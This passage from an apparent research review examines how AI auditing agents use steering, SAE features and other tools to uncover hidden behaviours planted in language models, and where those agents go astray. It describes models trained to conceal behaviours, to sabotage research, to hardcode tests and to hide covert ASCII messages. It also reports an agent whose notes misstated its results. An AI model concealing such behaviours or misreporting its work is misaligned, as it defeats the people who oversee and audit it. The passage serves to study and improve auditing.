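An agent can also change the target's behaviour with a written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the user's request and how fluent it was. The researchers also tested knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and resistance to harmful requests.

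No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written instruction without also causing more side effects overall. The simple difference of means did especially badly. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Neither of the two methods that steer with SAE features raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by as much as 0.1.

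The side effects also depended on the prompts. When Yang and colleagues moved from English to four other languages, the difference of means still raised the concept score by 0.31, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58. A steering strength that looks safe on an agent's first few prompts may therefore not be safe on later ones.

#### Averages hide what happens on single prompts

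The intended effect of steering also varies. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found substantial limits on both familiar and new prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that steering produced the opposite of the intended change on a significant share of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B". Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples.

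An overall improvement from steering can hide new errors. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking for more information and declining. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, steering corrected 107 errors but spoiled 52 of the 93 previously correct decisions it touched, for a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Another 46 errors turned into different errors.

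In one of their cases, steering makes the model ask the user for details instead of searching for flights. This is right if the user left out the departure city, wrong if the model should have declined the request, and harmful if the user had already given every detail. An agent that tests a steering direction on a single prompt sees only one of these outcomes.

### When the agent's own intervention looks like confirmation

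Suppose the steering works perfectly, with no side effects. In the savings-account example, the agent adds the "distrust of banks" direction and the chatbot writes about distrusting banks. The agent takes this as support for its hypothesis that distrust of banks explains the chatbot's advice.

But a chatbot with no bias against banks would probably have done the same. The test shows that the direction can produce such text when the tool adds it, but not that the direction was active in the conversations users complained about, or that the advice depended on it.

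The steering strength weakens the inference further. Suppose the feature's activity in the original conversations was 2, and the agent adds 40 to get a visible effect. Even if the feature played some part in the original advice, the experiment provides very little evidence about its effect at a twentieth of that strength.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that making things up, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to produce by steering, while complicated formatting rules often failed. The paper suggests that the easily steered behaviours may be "primitive" drives in the model. Whatever the explanation, if steering makes models deceptive this easily, a deceptive reply from a steered target is weak evidence that its training taught it to deceive.

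When an agent chooses a feature by its label and then steers with it, the steered text seems to confirm the label, but it would have matched the label whether or not the feature explained anything. How much this agreement should raise the agent's confidence depends on how independent the two tests are, as with any pair of tools.

### AuditBench's honesty steering

AuditBench measured a case in which steering misled an agent, although the false leads came from the target's statements about itself, not from a feature label. For each message the agent sent, the steering tool returned a normal reply alongside a steered one of at most 100 tokens, and the agent could continue either conversation.

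Sheshadri and colleagues built the honesty direction from two transcripts that were identical except for the last message, which was honest in one and deceptive in the other. They computed the difference between the target's activations at the final token of each transcript, and repeated this for every target because the same transcripts produce different activations in different models. The tool then added this direction to the activations of every token at layer 40, with a strength of 0.75. They hoped that a more honest target would reveal its hidden behaviour.

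Agents with this tool found the behaviour in 22.3% of 896 runs (about 200), compared with 35.5% of 896 runs (about 318) for chat alone. On the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker concealment training, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, from 40.2% with chat alone to roughly 29%.

The steered targets often admitted to misalignment that they did not have. Agents noticed the difference between the two replies and investigated the admissions instead of continuing with more productive questions.

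Showing steered and unsteered replies side by side draws attention to what the steering changed, since the replies otherwise differ only by random variation between samples. A hidden behaviour that appears equally in both, such as constant flattery, doesn't stand out in the comparison.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength in a way that would not have exposed the problem. They tried nine strengths on their 12 tuning models and measured how often a judge who knew the planted behaviour counted the steered replies as evidence for it. Stronger steering produced more evidence but less coherent text, so they chose a compromise. Their measure counted true admissions without penalising false ones, although an agent that doesn't know the planted behaviour sees both.

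#### A different direction did better

For the second steering tool, Sheshadri and colleagues derived directions by contrasting prefills designed to draw out a confession with harmless ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that", and averaging the differences over a few pairs. The tool otherwise worked like the first, with a strength of 1.25. Agents using it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, so it tied with the activation oracle as the best white-box tool.

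White-box tools helped only on some targets. On average, the five tools, including honesty steering, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with the stronger concealment training, average success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

It is unclear why one direction helped and the other hurt. Both push the target towards admitting something, so one might expect both to cause false admissions. Averaging over several pairs may have removed quirks of wording that remain with a single pair, but the experiment didn't vary the number of pairs on its own. For now, the comparison is mainly a reason to judge steering directions separately.

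### Controls and what each rules out

#### Random directions of equal size

A change after steering might be one that any large push to the activation would cause, whatever its direction. To test this, an agent can repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. Li and Li ran this test and also reversed the sign of their steering vector. The table gives the net gain in correct decisions.

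| Model | Chosen direction | Same direction reversed | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +16 | +25 on average, +50 at most |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +19 | +29 on average |

On Mistral, the other columns give no reason to think the chosen direction is special, although the gain of 12 would look like a modest success on its own. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

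One random direction isn't enough. If an agent tries $N$ of them and none matches the chosen direction, the smallest p-value it can report is

$$p = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

With four random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, which is weak evidence. Li and Li used 59 random directions in their later tests on three models, and none matched the chosen direction, giving a p-value of 0.017.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction hardly overlaps with any particular thing the model represents. If the chosen direction has a larger effect than a random one, that shows the direction matters, but not that its label is right. To test the label, the agent needs to compare the direction with other meaningful directions. If a feature for small print makes the savings chatbot discourage switching just as much as "distrust of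 banks" does, the result doesn't support the "distrust of banks" explanation over the small print one.

#### Several strengths

Sampling several replies at each of several steering strengths helps to distinguish a consistent effect from chance differences between replies. If the supposed effect appears only at strengths that garble the text, the most likely explanation is that steering has damaged the model.

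Weak steering is also worth checking for side effects. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from that particular direction rather than from any slight disturbance.

None of this protects against false confirmation. If steering along a direction makes the target write about banks, steering more strongly will probably make it write about banks more, whether or not that direction caused the original advice.

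#### Steering an unmodified model

An agent could check for false admissions like those in AuditBench by steering ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has none of the planted behaviours, with an honesty direction made in the same way. The agent can disregard any admissions that this model also makes, because they are an effect of the direction, but those that only the target makes are worth following up. AuditBench's agent could not make this comparison because it had no access to the unmodified model.

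A developer auditing its own model may have an earlier version to compare it with, but that version may already have the problem. A real sign of the problem would then appear in both models, and the agent would wrongly ignore it.

#### Removing the feature

Adding a feature tests whether it can produce a behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on it, the agent has to remove the feature in the conversations where the behaviour occurred. For an SAE feature, the tool subtracts that feature's own contribution:

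$$h' = h - z_f d_f$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1 that came from contrasting prompts, it removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

One can also very easily check whether $z_f$ is zero throughout the original conversation. If it is, the first formula has nothing to subtract, and the feature cannot have contributed to the reply.

Suppose the "distrust of banks" feature is active, and the savings chatbot discourages switching in 60 of 100 replies. After the agent removes the feature, the chatbot still discourages switching in 58. Adding the feature produced warnings about banks every time, but the chatbot evidently doesn't need it to give this advice. The agent should then look for another cause, although other components can sometimes take over when one is disabled.

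If the advice disappears when the agent removes the feature, the agent has much better evidence than it got from adding the feature, but not proof, because removal also has side effects. In Siu and colleagues' study, the most effective methods for suppressing refusals worked by removing a direction, and they also made social behaviours worse. So the agent needs to check that the chatbot still answers other questions about savings sensibly, and that removing a different feature of similar strength leaves the advice in place.

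## How agents handle noisy or faulty tool outputs

An agent could run controls on every result, but it has little reason to unless it suspects the result is wrong. Only one experiment appears to have deliberately corrupted the output of interpretability tools and measured how well an agent coped.

### Shuffled results

The experiment is in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain what each of 18 attention heads does when GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John. It could look up which earlier words a head attends to, and it could use activation patching. It also had the logit lens, which treats an activation $h$ from partway through the model as if it were the last one and converts it into a probability for every word:

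$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the activation, $W_U$ turns it into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each tool returns a list of numbers: attention weights, word probabilities or, for patching, changes in word probabilities. The researchers shuffled each list and mixed the shuffled version into the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

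The experiment tested $\alpha = 0$ and six levels from 0.5 to 1, with three runs at each. GPT-5, as the judge, matched the agent's description of each head to one of the published descriptions. Accuracy changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell substantially above that.

The agent may have recovered the signal by averaging its results. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the right name in a sentence of 14 tokens. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the right name keeps a weight of 0.27 while a random token gets 0.63, so this one result points to the wrong word. But the agent starts with results for ten sentences. If the software shuffles each result separately, the false peak moves between results, while the right name gets at least 0.27 every time. The right name then has the highest average weight unless the false peak lands on the same wrong position at least five times out of ten. At $\alpha =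 0.9$, it only has to land on the same wrong position twice, which is likely. An agent that only averaged its results would therefore do well up to about 0.7 and fail somewhere above that, much as Claude did.

The other explanation is that Claude remembered the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed heads by number and gave their roles. It named all three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and all four that keep the model from choosing the wrong one. It also made mistakes, such as adding two heads to the three that, in the published account, detect repeated names. The agent's instructions give the layer and number of the head it must explain, so it could have used these memories directly.

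Memory alone can't explain the results, since accuracy would then have stayed high even at $\alpha = 1$. Claude may still have used memory to fill in gaps when the evidence was partly readable. The researchers ran the noise test only on this task, where they have the best evidence of memorisation, so the test can't show whether memory helped. A circuit that Claude doesn't know would make a better test, but even that might not be enough. Claude said it didn't recognise another of the paper's circuits, which tracks which object is in which box, but still guessed roughly how it works from a single example sentence.

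Whichever explanation is right, the fact that an agent tolerates shuffled numbers is weak evidence that it can cope with a misleading tool. Shuffling produces errors that differ from one result to the next and tend to cancel out. A wrong feature label stays the same, so reading it on ten prompts doesn't cancel the error.

#### Follow-up experiments and grouping

Follow-up experiments give an agent a chance to catch a bad result. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Its follow-ups checked, for example, whether a head that finds the recipient of a gift also works with other verbs, or when the giver is a company. Across the paper's six tasks, the agent did about as well as a baseline in which Claude got the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

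This result may understate the value of the extra experiments. The score only measures agreement with published descriptions, some of which are doubtful, and both systems could rely on the same memorized information. The researchers still consider the agent's ability to test its ideas an important advantage, but they have no score that shows it.

In the last stage, Claude groups the components without running new experiments, which means this stage can't expose an earlier mistake. Its instructions also require it to assign every component to a group, so it can't set aside a description that looks unreliable.

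The researchers devised a separate test that checks the groups against the model itself. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, on the assumption that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. A score from −1 to 1 indicates whether heads are more similar to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. For the sentences about Mary and John, the agent's groups scored 0.03 on average, compared with 0.21 for the published groups and −0.28 for random ones. The agent's groups therefore reflect some of the real structure but miss much of it. The score doesn't indicate whether the structure was lost in the descriptions or in the sorting.

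### The tool-to-agent gap

In AuditBench, the tools themselves are noisy because most of their output is unrelated to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. The researchers then gave the tools to an agent that did not know the behaviour, and found that good evidence often did not improve its results.

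One reason is that agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. In the scaffolded version, another model writes a batch of prompts and the software runs them all. This raised the overall success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0%, the best result of any tool, while the plain version left the rate almost unchanged. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues add in their blog post that agents often called a productive tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary conversation.

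Noisy tools can also distract agents from better lines of inquiry, as honesty steering did by producing false admissions. On the easiest targets, summaries from the automated tester Petri lowered agents' success rate by 5 percentage points, as the agents relied on Petri's hypotheses instead of exploring for themselves.

Agents may read the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis, as with the SAE label about programming problems. One target model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Testing a tool with a judge who knows the answer therefore tends to overstate how useful the tool will be in a real audit.

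For each kind of training, the table compares the average success rate with the five white-box tools to that with chat alone.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | SFT | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | SFT | roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Synthetic documents | KTO (stronger) | down 3.5 points |
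| Example conversations | KTO (stronger) | down 3.8 points |

Each chat-only rate comes from 224 runs, so chance could account for two or three points, and the losses on the KTO targets are less certain than the general pattern. That pattern is plausible because an agent spends effort interpreting and following up a tool's output even when it contains little signal, and everything the agent writes about it counts towards its token limit. On the hardest group of targets (last row), 9 of the 12 added tools of all kinds did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

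The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. CHIVE gives some reason to doubt this, since much stronger models gained nothing from white-box tools there either. But CHIVE's predictors had to judge a proposed cause, while AuditBench's investigator has to find a behaviour, and an agent could improve at one task without improving at the other.

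### Filters between the tool and the agent

A tool can remove some of its noisy output before the agent reads it, as AuditBench's SAE tool does with its two filters for feature labels.

In the first filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 has instructions to keep features about specific subjects and to exclude a feature when in doubt. It must exclude several kinds of features, including those about punctuation, single words, code syntax, dates and generic AI behaviours such as explaining one's limitations. The second filter checks for a shared theme and drops positions that score below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this filter too, Haiku must reject features about the assistant's communication style.

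Some of the planted behaviours are of these kinds. Flattery and growing peppiness are styles of communication. Another target hides messages about AI welfare in its output as ASCII codes, which a label might well describe as formatting. If the SAE had features for these behaviours, the filters probably removed them. The theme score also disadvantages a single relevant feature among many unrelated ones, even if it is the one the agent needs.

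In the savings-account example, the filter could discard a feature labelled "assistant advises against change" as generic AI behaviour. It would probably keep the "distrust of banks" feature, because that label names a concrete subject. The filter would then make the false lead more prominent by removing the strongest alternative.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.4 much as they chose the steering strength, by trying several values on their 12 tuning targets and having a judge who knew the planted behaviour look for evidence of it. Lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many positions. But the tuning targets cover only six behaviours, most of them tied to a subject such as animal welfare, AI regulation or Russia's interests. They don't include flattery or peppiness, so the best cut-off for finding a subject may work poorly for finding a tone. AuditBench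 has no setting with the filters off, so nobody knows how many true signals the agent lost.

The logit lens tool filters by a calculation instead of a judgement. It compares the probabilities $p$ that a middle layer gives to the next word with the probabilities $q$ in the model's final prediction. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

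The tool keeps only positions where the divergence is above 12. With this formula, 12 means roughly that the middle layer's most likely words are more than 100,000 times less likely in the final prediction.

This filter suits a target that represents a word internally and then suppresses it. It removes positions where the middle layer and the final prediction agree, so it could discard an obvious sign of a behaviour that the target does not suppress. A high divergence also does not guarantee that the target is suppressing a word. The matrix $W_U$ fits the activations of the last layer, and applying it to a middle layer can produce odd words that have little to do with what the model is computing. The filter may then keep those words and present them to the agent as the most interesting part of the output.

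The prompts limit what the tool can output, even before any filtering. Most of the 50 prompts ask the target about itself, for example what it is optimising for that users don't know about. A behaviour that appears only when an Anthropic researcher is in the conversation may not show up in the activations on such prompts. None of the white-box tools helped agents find that behaviour.

### Errors without an error message

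A false feature label looks just like a true one. Software researchers call this kind of fault a silent error. The term usually means that a tool's output has the correct format and raises no error message, but its content is wrong (*RITE*, 2026). Several experiments have measured how often language models notice such errors, though none used interpretability tools.

In an early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave models simple sums and the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and their accuracy fell by as much as 47% below what they achieved without a calculator. A short message warning that the tool can be wrong and asking them to check its output helped most of the models. GPT-3.5's accuracy when reasoning step by step rose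 from 46% to 81%.

Models did better when Sun and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject the calculator's output. Without any warning, GPT-4 correctly judged 92% of an even mix of right and wrong outputs, compared with 62% for the smaller Command-R. Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far off the number was. Models also caught errors more often on sums they could solve themselves.

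The researchers then tried a short chain of tools from a household robot. An object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple and pass the mistake on to the program that plans the robot's actions. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the image, the task and one tool's output, and had them decide whether to accept that output. The models' best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69 out of 100 for judging the detector's output and 65 for the planner's.

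All of these models are old, and they were asked to judge a particular output. An agent in the middle of an investigation has other tasks to do at the same time. Kraishan (2026) tested six models in that situation in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 1,920 trials. The agents carried out tasks in simulated systems, such as booking travel or managing files, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. In the silent condition, the tool might return a number that was off by 20 to 60%, or a list with one item missing. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

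| What happened to the tool call | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 26.8% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Tool missing | 91.2% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% |

The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents recognised the error, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the call had succeeded. If the same rate of false alarms applies when a value is wrong, the share of errors that agents really noticed is

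$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

In the other direction, an agent that noticed an error without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, AuditBench's investigator, was one of the models. Kraishan also added an instruction to Haiku's prompt to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Across runs with and without thinking turned on, Haiku flagged 60.6% of the silent errors before the change and 59.6% after it. The warning that helped in the calculator test also told models that the tool could be wrong, which may be more useful than only asking them to check. Judging a single output is also easier than noticing a problem while carrying out a plan.

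Reasoning before answering didn't help either. Across three pairs of models, the reasoning version detected faults of all kinds 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning version. It changed its next action more often but was no more likely to recover. Three pairs are too few to generalize to all reasoning models, and none includes a 2026 frontier model.

Silent errors had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. Runs with silent errors ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan warns that this is not very reassuring, because a wrong value that the agent only reads will change what it reports rather than what it does. Such errors still matter in an audit, where the report is the only result.

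Faults are easier to detect in these experiments than they would be with interpretability tools, for two reasons. First, Kraishan's faults occurred only once, so an agent could repeat the call and see a different value, whereas an SAE returns the same wrong label every time. Second, the agents could compare a result with some expectation. A model can estimate the product of two numbers or notice that a list has become shorter, but it usually has no independent expectation of what a numbered feature should represent.

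Software that checks outputs automatically has a similar weakness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a detector that compares tool outputs with a set of rules, using faults copied from real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 errors that the rules could express in terms of structured values, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text, which is the form that feature labels and activation descriptions take. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of the runs with such spread still passed the check on the final task.

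*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, points out that a limitation at one stage can carry over into later analysis unless the agent records where each result came from. For a feature label, this record would include the passages the labelling model read. With these passages, an agent could see that all the examples behind the label "distrust of banks" were about banks, and then test the feature on a phone contract.

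## Anchoring and confirmation in agents' investigations

An agent that can see the passages behind a label must still think to test the label on a phone contract. Once it has a hypothesis about banks, its next ten questions may all be about banks. It may have got stuck on its first idea, as a reader of the transcript will probably conclude, but other faults produce much the same transcript and need different remedies.

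### Four faults that look alike

Anchoring means giving the first finding too much weight. If the evidence is the same, its order shouldn't matter. Suppose the agent starts out 10% sure that the savings chatbot has a bias against banks, and then gets two results. One is a feature label that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The other is a test in which the chatbot also discourages people from changing phone company, which is eight times as likely if the hypothesis is false. The odds become

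$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{18}$$

so the agent should end up about 5% sure, whichever result came first. To test for anchoring, a researcher can give both results to fresh copies of the agent, in both orders. If the copies that read the label first stay much surer of the bank hypothesis, they are anchoring.

An agent can also weigh its results correctly but run only tests that its hypothesis is bound to pass. In a rule-discovery task, for example, someone has a secret rule for sequences of three numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8, 10, 12 and hears that it fits too. But that sequence also fits "any rising numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would have told the two rules apart, because it fits only the second. To find this fault in a transcript, a reader has to check what the main rival hypothesis predicted for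 each query. If it nearly always predicted the same answer as the agent's favoured hypothesis, the agent chose its tests badly.

An agent can misread the results of a good test. Suppose it suspects that a chatbot distrusts banks. It asks about phone contracts, the chatbot advises against switching, and the agent notes that the distrust seems to extend to other large companies. One check is to ask a reader who doesn't know the hypothesis to interpret the same reply. Another is to show the agent the opposite result. If it counts that as support too, its conclusion didn't depend on the result.

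Finally, the agent may stop exploring too early. It follows one lead, gets a plausible answer and reports it with most of its budget left. If a researcher tells it to continue, an agent with only this fault will move on to phone contracts, while an anchored one will ask more questions about banks.

In the closest thing to a direct test of anchoring, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put random wrong answers into models' conversation histories, and the models copied them. But the models were answering a fixed question and couldn't choose what to test next, so the experiment doesn't show how much an early idea distorts an investigation.

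### Separate starts

In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that Trenton Bricken and colleagues had built to play the auditing game with the model that exploits grader biases. The agent could use chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it won 13% of the time, and the researchers noticed that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When they ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

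One of Anthropic's examples shows how an early success can narrow an agent's investigation too soon. The agent uses an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often, checks it, and exclaims "BINGO!" The hypothesis is right and the check was fair, but bottled water is only one of about fifty biases, and the goal of the game is to find what lies behind them. An agent that spends the rest of its run on drinks will lose the game even though its finding is true.

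Starting several copies of an agent separately can help because each begins without the others' notes, and chance differences in their first few questions lead to different first findings. One copy might find chocolate in recipes and suspect a fault related to food, while another might find reminders to vote and suspect political influence. Someone who reads both reports then needs an explanation that covers both findings, since neither copy's original idea does.

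The increase from 13% to 42% doesn't show that this is what happened, though. Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a reading group's outline of Anthropic's full report of the same name, notes that the outer agent starts from ten randomly chosen reports. If each has an independent 13% chance of containing the answer, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

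An outer agent would therefore reach 42% without investigating anything itself, if it recognised a right answer a little more than half the time. Ten attempts would help regardless of why the other runs had failed. Anchoring could be the reason, but Anthropic also mentions that the agents have trouble keeping track of a long investigation, and Boyer lists a failure to page through tool results as a weakness.

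The pooled version also uses far more computing. Boyer gives three to eight hours for a single run, so ten reports take 30 to 80 hours, while the 13% comes from agents that had one run each. A better comparison would give one agent the same total time. To isolate anchoring, researchers could force ten runs to begin with the same finding, let another ten begin with different ones, and pool each set the same way. If the varied set did clearly better, the different first findings would be a good explanation for its advantage.

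Separate starts don't always help. The copies are the same model with the same instructions, so they may all think of the same things first. Boyer describes a version of the investigator that had only conversation tools and made 50 attempts at each of ten planted behaviours. The two behaviours it failed to identify were hardcoding test cases and sabotaging research by deliberately doing it badly. An outer agent has nothing useful to combine when no single run has much chance of finding the answer.

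The agent's success rates may be lower on a new target, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. The researchers took steps against overfitting but still list this as a limitation.

### Hypotheses from another agent

An agent's anchor can come from the material it is given. In one AuditBench setting, the agent could read summaries of conversations between Petri, the automated tester, and the target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on every target with 106 starting instructions and kept the 50 transcripts in which the target's behaviour was scored as most concerning or bizarre.

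Agents with this tool found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. Runs that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often. Half of these runs used their probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. None of the 14 planted behaviours involves self-preservation, so these were all false leads. These ideas probably came from Petri's starting instructions, many of which give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage. Fifty summaries of such conversations make self-preservation seem natural to investigate.

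Petri raised the success rate from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. These changes almost cancel out, so the overall deficit of about 41 runs in 896 comes from the other 12 behaviours. Petri's summaries helped where its conversations happened to bring out the behaviour.

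Relying on Petri in this way looks like anchoring mixed with at least one other fault. The agent tested borrowed ideas, as an anchored agent would. It also probed a third as often, which could just be a failure to explore if it treated 50 conversations by someone else as a substitute for its own. Reading the summaries didn't count towards its token limit, so it had room for more probes. To separate the faults, researchers could let the agent investigate alone for half its budget before showing it the summaries. If late summaries helped and early ones hurt, the order would be the cause of the harm.

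The agents seem instead to have misread the evidence about the model that becomes more peppy as a conversation goes on. The summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents called it sycophancy. The mistake is understandable, because sycophancy is a familiar problem in chatbots and often involves enthusiasm. The agents could probably have distinguished the two explanations with two short conversations. In one, the user would make a false claim, which a sycophantic model should agree with in its first reply. In the other, the user would ask only for unit conversions, and a peppy model should still get more cheerful.

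It is less clear whether an earlier belief caused that misreading, because an agent with no favoured hypothesis can also fail to think of the right one. Testing this would require giving the summaries to an agent that had not yet formed a view of the target. If it also answered "sycophancy", the fault would lie in how the model reads such descriptions, and agents started separately would all repeat the error.

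### One investigation from start to finish

Anthropic has also released a 781-turn transcript of an agent investigating the model with the grader biases, and it shows several of these faults. The agent could chat with the model, query it without the usual chat format, search the training data in two ways, and keep notes in files. Most of its early calls were chat queries, but it found the root cause by searching the training data. No tool that reads activations appears in the transcript, so it is evidence about how an agent handles a hypothesis, and only indirectly about interpretability.

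#### The first hypothesis

The agent starts by asking the target to describe itself and gets a quotation from Jane Austen. It asks what the target can help with and gets a reminder to vote, then asks about the weather and gets film recommendations. By turn 15 the agent suspects that training has made the target insert certain topics into its replies.

The agent then asks what 2 + 2 is. The target answers "4.0" and adds trivia about ancient mathematics. The decimal point later turned out to be one of the biases described in the training data. But the agent mentioned only the trivia in its notes from these early turns, perhaps because it was looking for inserted topics and a decimal point isn't one.

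At turn 31 the agent proposes that the cause is a reward model that gave high scores to this kind of content. In later notes it expands this into a theory about commercial interests, in which bottled water benefits the water industry and advice to open several accounts benefits banks. Voting reminders and Jane Austen don't fit very well, and the agent lists them as "cultural/civic biases" of the same reward model. It also claims that insertions occur in more than 90% of tested conversations, but 5 of the target's first 25 chat replies contained none, and the log doesn't mention those five. The share may have been higher in later conversations, but the early notes include no count, so we can't tell.

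The agent could not have corrected this theory by chatting more with the model, because a model trained with a biased grader and a model trained on documents about biased graders might both recommend bottled water. Searching the training data could distinguish the two cases. The agent did this at turn 126 and found more than 175 passages about such biases, many of them citing an invented study, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024". It then wrote that it had been wrong about the root cause.

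To its credit, the agent gave up the theory of commercial bias as soon as it saw evidence that contradicted it, even after holding the theory for about a hundred turns. It revised its notes less thoroughly. It deleted its original log and a file called "alternative_hypotheses", but left another file in which it had blamed commercial interests.

#### The second hypothesis

At turn 140 the agent submitted a report that attributed the target's habits to fictional research about grader biases. This was nearly right but left out the target's general aim of pleasing the grader. The agent submitted a second report at turn 149. Its next turn begins "You're right - I shouldn't settle for what I have", apparently in reply to a prompt telling the agent to keep going.

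The agent then listed sensible alternatives, including that the invented study might describe real biases. To test them, it asked the target about the causes of the First World War, a leaky tap and pasta sauce. The answers couldn't favour one alternative over another, because every hypothesis on the list allowed for answers that mentioned films and chocolate. The agent's next searches of the training data couldn't do so either. One looked for passages containing "Thompson", "Oxford" and "2024", which can only return passages about the study the agent already believed in.

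Several replies did contradict its list of behaviours:

| The agent asked about | The reply | The agent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefits of apples | recommended consulting a healthcare professional, which the target supposedly avoids, and mentioned chocolate | noted the chocolate |
| Reducing a carbon footprint | mentioned climate change, which the target supposedly avoids | suggested that the bias might be more specific |
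| A Python function | used ordinary Python naming, which the target supposedly avoids, and added reassurance about maths | noted the reassurance |
| Tying a shoelace, with no irrelevant extras | contained no films, products or trivia | said the instruction seemed to suppress some behaviours |

At turn 202 the agent summarised these results in its notes, writing that every behaviour it had tested matched the training data exactly, and that the target showed the behaviours even when directly told not to. The table and two of the agent's own comments contradict both statements. This is the clearest case in the transcript of the agent interpreting results in favour of a hypothesis. The error is more damaging because the agent rereads its notes later, when it can no longer see the original replies.

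#### From one invented study to everything

According to a summary published with the transcript, the agent later found references to more invented studies and more biases. At turn 738 it made what the summary calls a critical discovery, that the behaviours also appear when the target talks about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. The agent reasoned that no study of reward models would have covered such subjects, so the training data must also contain fabricated material about them.

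A model that has learned to put an atomic number after every chemical element will do so when it discusses the copper in a coin. This simpler, narrower hypothesis predicted exactly what the agent found, but the agent took the finding as evidence for a broader one. It also counted mistakes about hurricanes and sewing stitches as evidence for the broader hypothesis, although language models make such mistakes without any special training.

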